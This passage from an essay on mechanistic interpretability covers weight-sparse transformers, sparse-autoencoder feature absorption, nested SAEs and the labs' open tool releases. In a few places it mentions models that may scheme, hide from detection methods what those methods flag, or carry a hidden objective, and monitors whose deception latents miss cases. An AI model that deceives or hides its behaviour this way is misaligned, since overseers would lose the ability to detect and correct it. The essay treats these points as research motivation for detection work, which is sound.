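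In an ordinary model, each neuron is connected to thousands of others, so the model can spread a concept over many neurons. If each neuron has only a few dozen connections, spreading a concept is harder, so training favours keeping it in one place.

The models were small versions of the GPT-2 design, trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually removed more over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could return if later updates made it large enough to be kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the model.

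They then looked for circuits, which are the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it. Each part i had a switch with a setting τᵢ:

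output of part i = its normal value if τᵢ > 0, and its average value otherwise

The average came from all the training data, so a switched-off part could not pass on anything about the current input. The algorithm adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of parts still on. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the researchers used a smooth curve in its place when calculating how to adjust it.

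### How a model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer combines its input into two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

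To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is `print("hello world`, split into four tokens, and the attention head gives a token a score of 5 if it contains an opening quotation mark and 0 otherwise. The head turns the scores into shares of its attention by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so the token with the opening quotation mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98%.

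| Token | Any quotation mark? | Which kind? | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 1 | +1 | 98% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head adds up the values in the third column, weighted by attention, and gets 0.98. This is positive, so the model predicts a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the result would have been −0.98.

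The researchers confirmed that this circuit could do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. Across their tasks, removing only the task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance.

A second circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. When a Python list contains another list, the code may have to end with two closing brackets instead of one. The model estimated the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it add a bracket to a simple list by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment above the list.

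These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a plausible label, because they concerned inputs the circuit had not been fitted on and could have been wrong. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have found it without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the bracket circuit had 283, and parts the researchers left out of their account had another 1,217. The researchers thought that circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

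### Smaller circuits at a much higher cost

To test whether sparse weights led to smaller circuits, the researchers pruned an ordinary model that predicted text about as well as the sparse one. At the same level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. This is a fair comparison of two ways to train a model, but it does not show that the method explains models better than SAEs or Anthropic's attribution graphs, which the researchers did not test on the same tasks.

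Making a model sparser simplified its circuits but made it worse at predicting text. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both circuit simplicity and text prediction, because it allowed more possible connections. The researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues thought that better techniques could reduce the difference, but that sparse models would probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They concluded that nobody could use the method to train an interpretable frontier model from scratch.

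The team had two plans for making it useful anyway. The main one, according to the team's forum post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, was to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn from it how such systems think in general. This would help with frontier models only if large ordinary models use similar circuits, which the team thought plausible but had little evidence for.

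The other plan was to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. The researchers trained "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These are early results, since both models had only four layers. The researchers hoped to use bridges to study narrow subjects, such as deception, in larger models.

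They noted that each bridge can be seen as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. OpenAI had therefore kept the basic idea of SAEs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the new method a "promising complement" to analysing ordinary models after training.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, within days of DeepMind's team giving up on near-complete reverse-engineering, Gao (2025) defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving two main reasons. He compared understanding a model's mechanism to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step. Without one, a programmer can only print out a few values at a time and guess, which is slow and often misleading. Researchers who want to know whether a model is scheming may be in a similar position if they can only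 observe its behaviour.

Gao's other reason was that future AI may be very different from today's. If researchers do not know why a safety method works, they cannot tell when it will stop working. He thought many pragmatic methods would certainly fail eventually, and that their users were only hoping they would last long enough.

He also disagreed that full understanding is too vague a goal to measure progress towards. He proposed two kinds of test:

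- Explain when each feature is active, replace the model's activations with the ones that the explanations predict, and see whether the model still works as well. The 2024 SAE paper had tried a simple version of this on GPT-2.
- Check a circuit by causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that this should make no difference.

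Gao wrote that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of such tests that he and his colleagues could think of. He saw this as an advantage because it leaves plenty of room to improve, and he suggested starting with weaker tests and working towards stricter ones. He included his own team's work in this judgement. Its circuits had not passed full causal scrubbing, and neurons picked at random from the sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

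Gao gave no figures and did not specify the tests, so readers cannot check the claim. If the claim is right, it is a harsher judgment of the field than most outside critics had made. As long as every method scores zero on the strict tests, researchers cannot use them to tell whether a better score on a weaker test brings a method closer to passing the strict ones. Gao's weaker tests could therefore mislead researchers, as reconstruction error had misled DeepMind's team, though they are at least closer to what he wants because they check explanations directly.

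He thought researchers had too little incentive to use stricter tests, because a more rigorous paper's results may look no more impressive than the last paper's. As evidence of progress, he said that a well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team could now explain tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, because the earlier researchers had explained an existing model and his team had trained new ones to be easy to explain.

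One commenter replied that no person could fully understand a model, because it inherits more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. The commenter argued that asking one question at a time does not avoid this, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong. Gao might instead settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this goal, but thought it was hard in practice because models compensate for disabled parts, and asked why anyone would still call it ambitious.

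I find this a convincing objection to the words "full understanding", but a less convincing one to the research. The commenter liked most of Gao's projects, thought many of them more likely to remain useful for future AI, and suspected that the two of them would largely agree on what to do. Another commenter gave a better reason for continuing. If developers use a pragmatic method to correct a model's behaviour, they may teach the model to hide what the method detects. If they understood the cause of the behaviour, they might be able to remove it instead.

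Gao added in the comments that the post was his personal opinion and did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. In its more restrained announcement, OpenAI called the work on sparse models "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's chain of thought, but warned that relying only on the chain of thought could fail in the future.

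### No documented link to the critics

OpenAI did not say that outside criticism led to either change of method, so the published record shows only that the changes came after some of the criticism. The move to SAEs has an obvious explanation other than criticism. In May 2023, OpenAI listed neurons with several meanings as a limitation, and Anthropic and others then published encouraging results with SAEs, which were designed for that problem.

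Gao and colleagues gave a technical reason for moving to sparse models. Existing methods, including SAEs, simplify a model by treating some complicated computations as single steps that nobody fully understands. The resulting circuits may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of steps rather than how the model works. Among works that argue for alternatives to sparse activations, they cited a sceptical forum post by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, "Activation space interpretability may be doomed", so they had read at least some outside criticism. But they did not cite AxBench, the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, or DeepMind's announcement about SAEs.

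Those negative results were also about practical tasks, so a lab responding to them would probably have looked for something more practical, as DeepMind did. OpenAI instead chose a method that is even further from practical use but has a better chance of producing complete explanations. Staff changes may have mattered too. The 2024 paper came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left by the time it appeared, and Gao was the only person who worked on both that paper and the 2025 one.

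The closest match between a criticism and a change is in how OpenAI judged explanations. Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall in 2023, and Gao and colleagues did the same for latents in 2024. Gao and colleagues faulted OpenAI's earlier score for depending too much on recall, nearly the same point Huang and colleagues had made with their example of the years. Tillman, who had discussed the outside test with Huang and colleagues, was a core contributor to the 2024 paper. But that paper does not cite them, and it illustrates the fault with a neuron that Gao himself had found before May 2023. The neuron responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still received a high score.

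## Open dictionaries and tools released by the labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all released interpretability tools for open models, whose weights anyone can download. None of the three has released a dictionary for the models it sells, so outside researchers have tested SAEs mostly on small open models, often with dictionaries that DeepMind trained.

| Date | Release | Models | Contents | Stated purpose |
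|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | GPT-2 small | SAEs, training code and a viewer for latents | Further research on SAEs |
| July 2024 | DeepMind's Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models, and some transcoders | Ambitious projects such as tracing circuits |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's circuit-tracing software | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at first | Code for attribution graphs and a web interface | Letting anyone build on Anthropic's method |
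| December 2025 | DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 | All five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and some dictionaries that span several layers | Debugging odd behaviour and auditing AI agents |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's natural language autoencoders | Several open models of 7B to 70B | Trained autoencoders, training code and a web interface | Further research on the method |

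DeepMind justified the first Gemma Scope partly by pointing out the limits of existing SAEs, including its competitors'. Most SAEs for modern models covered only one layer, and the best known were for Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, so other researchers could not easily build on them. Tracing a computation through a model takes an SAE at every layer, which few academic groups could afford to train.

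### Critics tested what the labs had released

Gemma Scope came out before the main negative studies of SAEs, so it can't have been a response to them. The three studies that DeepMind later cited, published between October 2024 and February 2025, all relied heavily on it, as did DeepMind's own failed test. The release therefore made much of the criticism possible. An OpenAI release had also enabled criticism in 2023, when Huang and colleagues tested the company's published explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

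Most of the published evidence against SAEs therefore comes from dictionaries that DeepMind trained for fairly small models. Nobody outside Anthropic could run AxBench on the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which might have done better because it was much larger, or worse because about 65% of its latents were dead. Because DeepMind released its dictionaries, they were tested in ways that the other two labs' largest dictionaries were not, so the number of negative results about each lab's work is a poor guide to its quality.

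### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, one of the defects that outsiders found in Gemma Scope, later led DeepMind to change how it trained its dictionaries. Two months after the release, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and measured how often specific latents activate in place of general ones.

"A is for Absorption" tested Gemma Scope's SAEs on a concept with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the SAE latent whose direction was most similar to the probe's. The latents varied widely in quality, and no Gemma Scope SAE did as well as the linear probes.

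One latent in an early layer seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", although a linear probe could classify that word and the model could spell it. A latent for "short" activated instead. Compared with the main latent, its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

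Chanin and colleagues checked that this affected the model's answer. Switching off the "short" latent affected the answer far more than switching off any other latent, but it had no significant effect after they removed the S direction from that latent. The SAE's version of this word carried the information about its first letter in the latent for "short".

The pressure to use few latents causes absorption. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, with s the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short". On "short", the model's activation is s + t. An SAE can reconstruct this with two latents that each have the value 1, for a total of 2. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can instead point the "short" latent halfway between s and t, give it the value √2, or about 1.41, and leave the S latent at zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second, which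 has absorption, gets a smaller penalty because its total is smaller.

The researchers confirmed this explanation on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature failed to respond exactly when both were present.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it. The measure used probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single specific latent clearly dominates.

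A missed "short" is harmless, but a monitor might rely on a latent for deception that is inactive on one kind of deception. Reading the examples that activate the latent most would not reveal the gap, because they would not include the missed cases.

### How nested dictionaries reduce absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that absorption costs more than it saves. Like Russian nesting dolls, their dictionaries contain smaller ones. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all the nested dictionaries:

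loss = Σₘ ‖x − x′ₘ‖²

Here x′ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The researchers also limited how many latents could be active.

To see how this works, suppose that a small dictionary contains only the S latent and a large one contains both latents. On "short", an active S latent lets the small dictionary reconstruct s but not t, for a squared error of 1. If the S latent is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs neither, and the squared error is 2. The large dictionary's error is zero either way. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the latents, the losses are:

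| | S latent | "Short" latent | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| With absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

Unlike ordinary training, which favours absorption, nested training favours keeping both latents active. The small and large dictionaries use the same value for the S latent, so it cannot be active for the small one and inactive for the large one.

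On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the new SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary one needed three. It was also better at removing one concept without affecting others, but it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

These gains are large and the drawback is small, but Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption with the same first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues had used. The results show that nested training fixes most of the problem for spelling, but only suggest that it would do so for concepts such as deception. Bussmann and colleagues called for more work on whether the latents help with practical tasks.

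Nested training also creates a new problem, which researchers call hedging. In the example, the small dictionary could reduce its error further by tilting the S latent's direction slightly towards t, which would mix a little of "short" into every word that starts with S. According to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page, David Chanin released his own set of nested SAEs for that model in April 2025. The accompanying post, *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, reports that in toy models hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions, so training has to balance the two.

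*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that an SAE learns the same important features in each training run or at each level of sparsity.

### Did DeepMind adopt it because of absorption?

Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a version of the nested loss. In the forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the only reason its interpretability team gave for using this loss was that earlier work had shown it helps reduce feature absorption.

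In the public announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the Google DeepMind team wrote that the training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". That claim is too strong for the published evidence. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported no absorption rate for the new dictionaries. They also left open whether nested SAEs help with feature splitting, a related problem in which a general latent breaks up entirely into specific ones. Outsiders can now measure both absorption and feature splitting because the dictionaries are public.

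This is a well-documented case of a lab acting on an outside finding. Researchers at LASR Labs, a London research programme, discovered absorption using DeepMind's own dictionaries. DeepMind's team listed it among the flaws of SAEs in March 2025 and cited it again when explaining the new training method. The discovery was independent of DeepMind, but the remedy was not fully so, because Neel Nanda of DeepMind co-wrote the nested-SAE paper with three others.

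The nested loss was also a modest change. It improved a dictionary that DeepMind wanted to train anyway, and nobody on the team had to give up a line of research. Chanin and colleagues had described absorption as a fundamental limitation that made latents unreliable as classifiers, and the nested loss addresses only part of their objection.

### What DeepMind changed because of its own tests

DeepMind's own work also led to a change in the data used to train SAEs for chat models. In the harmful-intent experiment, the first suite's chat SAEs improved after the team trained them on real conversations, so Smith and colleagues recommended fine-tuning an SAE already trained on ordinary text on some chat data.

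McDougall and colleagues used this method for Gemma Scope 2. They took user prompts from two public collections of conversations, had the Gemma chat models write the replies, and fine-tuned the SAEs on the resulting conversations. Gemma Scope 2 has a chat version of every dictionary. Fine-tuned SAEs still did worse than a linear probe in the earlier experiment, so training a probe is probably still the better way to detect harmful intent.

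The team also added a penalty, developed during the same project, for latents that are active very often. The penalty removed all latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. Both changes addressed problems that the team itself had found while testing SAEs on a practical task.

### A larger suite after SAEs became a lower priority

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, nearly nine months after announcing that it was deprioritising SAE research. The work had started well before the release, as the technical paper is dated 16 September. The paper cites another from October, so the team must have kept revising it after that date.

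Google DeepMind addressed the apparent contradiction in its forum post, writing that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs but still hoped the dictionaries would be useful to other researchers. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues gave two further reasons for releasing them: a surge of recent work using SAEs to study how models behave, and the quality of the research that the first release had made possible.

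The new suite mostly combines existing methods, which is consistent with the team's decision in March to keep using SAEs but stop trying to improve them. In the technical paper, the team wrote that it was interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour, but less excited about new SAE designs.

The suite was still a large investment. According to Google DeepMind, producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. The first suite needed roughly a fifth as much storage, so by that measure DeepMind put more into dictionaries after lowering their priority than before. But researchers' time may be a better measure of priority, because a lab with plenty of computing power can release a very large suite without making it the main concern of its interpretability team. The technical paper has six authors, and McDougall did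 most of the work.

McDougall and colleagues also asked outsiders to look for weaknesses. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, comparing steering vectors with steering by latents, and testing how robust claims about the meanings of latents are. For the last problem, they cited Huang and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who had found OpenAI's neuron explanations unreliable. For some settings, McDougall and colleagues released several versions of a dictionary, each trained from different random starting values, so that others can test how much the results vary between runs.

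DeepMind released the first suite before most of the criticism and designed the second partly to invite more of it. I think this is one of the more useful ways a lab can respond to critics, because it makes it easier to prove the lab wrong.

### Anthropic's circuit-tracing software

On 29 May 2025, two months after publishing its attribution graphs for Claude, Anthropic released software that makes such graphs for open models. Researchers can use the software, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), to trace how a model arrived at an answer, label and share the graph, and test an explanation by changing the values of features and observing what the model writes. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the code, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface.

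Anthropic's software for making attribution graphs needs dictionaries for the model under study. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic relied on transcoders that DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope and released the year before.

DeepMind then built on Anthropic's method. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer of every model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. McDougall and colleagues used both kinds to repeat one of Anthropic's comparisons on Gemma 3 1B. As Anthropic had found with Claude, cross-layer transcoders produced simpler graphs, in which fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence on the answer. This is a useful replication by a competitor, though simpler graphs are not necessarily more accurate.

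Anthropic said the release was meant to make it easier for others to study language models, and cited Dario Amodei's argument that understanding of AI was lagging far behind its capabilities. It did not mention outside criticism as a reason. But the release let outsiders look for the method's limits on prompts Anthropic had not chosen. Anthropic also included graphs it had not yet analysed and invited people to find interesting circuits in them.

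### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's release of May 2026 replaced the dictionary with text. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Write h for the original activation, V for the copy that writes and R for the copy that reconstructs. Training reduces

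loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description scores well if R can reconstruct the activation from it. This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised large departures from that style.

The finished autoencoders reproduced 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions usually get the general subject right but sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and don't rely on single claims.

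The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affected what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. So the description had captured something that affected the answer, though not reliably enough to treat it as a transcript of the model's computation.

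Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's three lead authors, joined Anthropic after being a lead author of the critical study on SAE probing. The new paper lists gaps in what SAEs cover as one reason for trying a different method. Anthropic may have gained the critic's experience simply by hiring him, and citations and acknowledgements do not record that kind of influence.

Anthropic released the code and an interface on Neuronpedia for several open models. A commenter in instagraham's Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* listed the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the rabbit test on one of these models, or compare the descriptions with a linear probe, which would be the obvious baseline for a known property.

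### What outsiders still cannot check

The case studies that make natural language autoencoders interesting are mostly about Claude. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. The explanation is plausible, and the Anthropic team supported it with other methods. Outsiders can't check it independently, because they would need the early version of the model, its activations, the autoencoder and the training data, all of which are private.

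For the same reason, only Anthropic can test whether SAE latents steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than simple contrastive vectors do, or whether a linear probe would have detected the bad behaviour that latents flagged during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

Releasing the dictionaries alone would not help much. An SAE takes a model's activations as input, and a customer who can only send prompts to Claude or GPT-4 never sees them. A lab would have to publish the model's weights, which none of the three does for its best models, or run the dictionary itself and let researchers query it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published examples of latents from their large dictionaries, but examples cannot show how often a latent misses what it should detect. Chanin and colleagues found the missed "short" only because they could run both the model and the dictionary on words they chose.

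Open models are good enough for testing whether a method works at all, but they are less useful for judging claims about a particular commercial model or about much larger models. If a critic shows that SAEs fail on a 9B model, outsiders can't use public tools to check a lab's reply that its private dictionary is better. They also can't check whether a simpler method would have matched a success that a lab reports on its private model.

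An outside evaluator working inside a lab could settle some of these questions, but only with access to activations and the freedom to choose the baselines. Prompts and answers alone would probably not be enough. In Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective was the one limited to prompts and answers.
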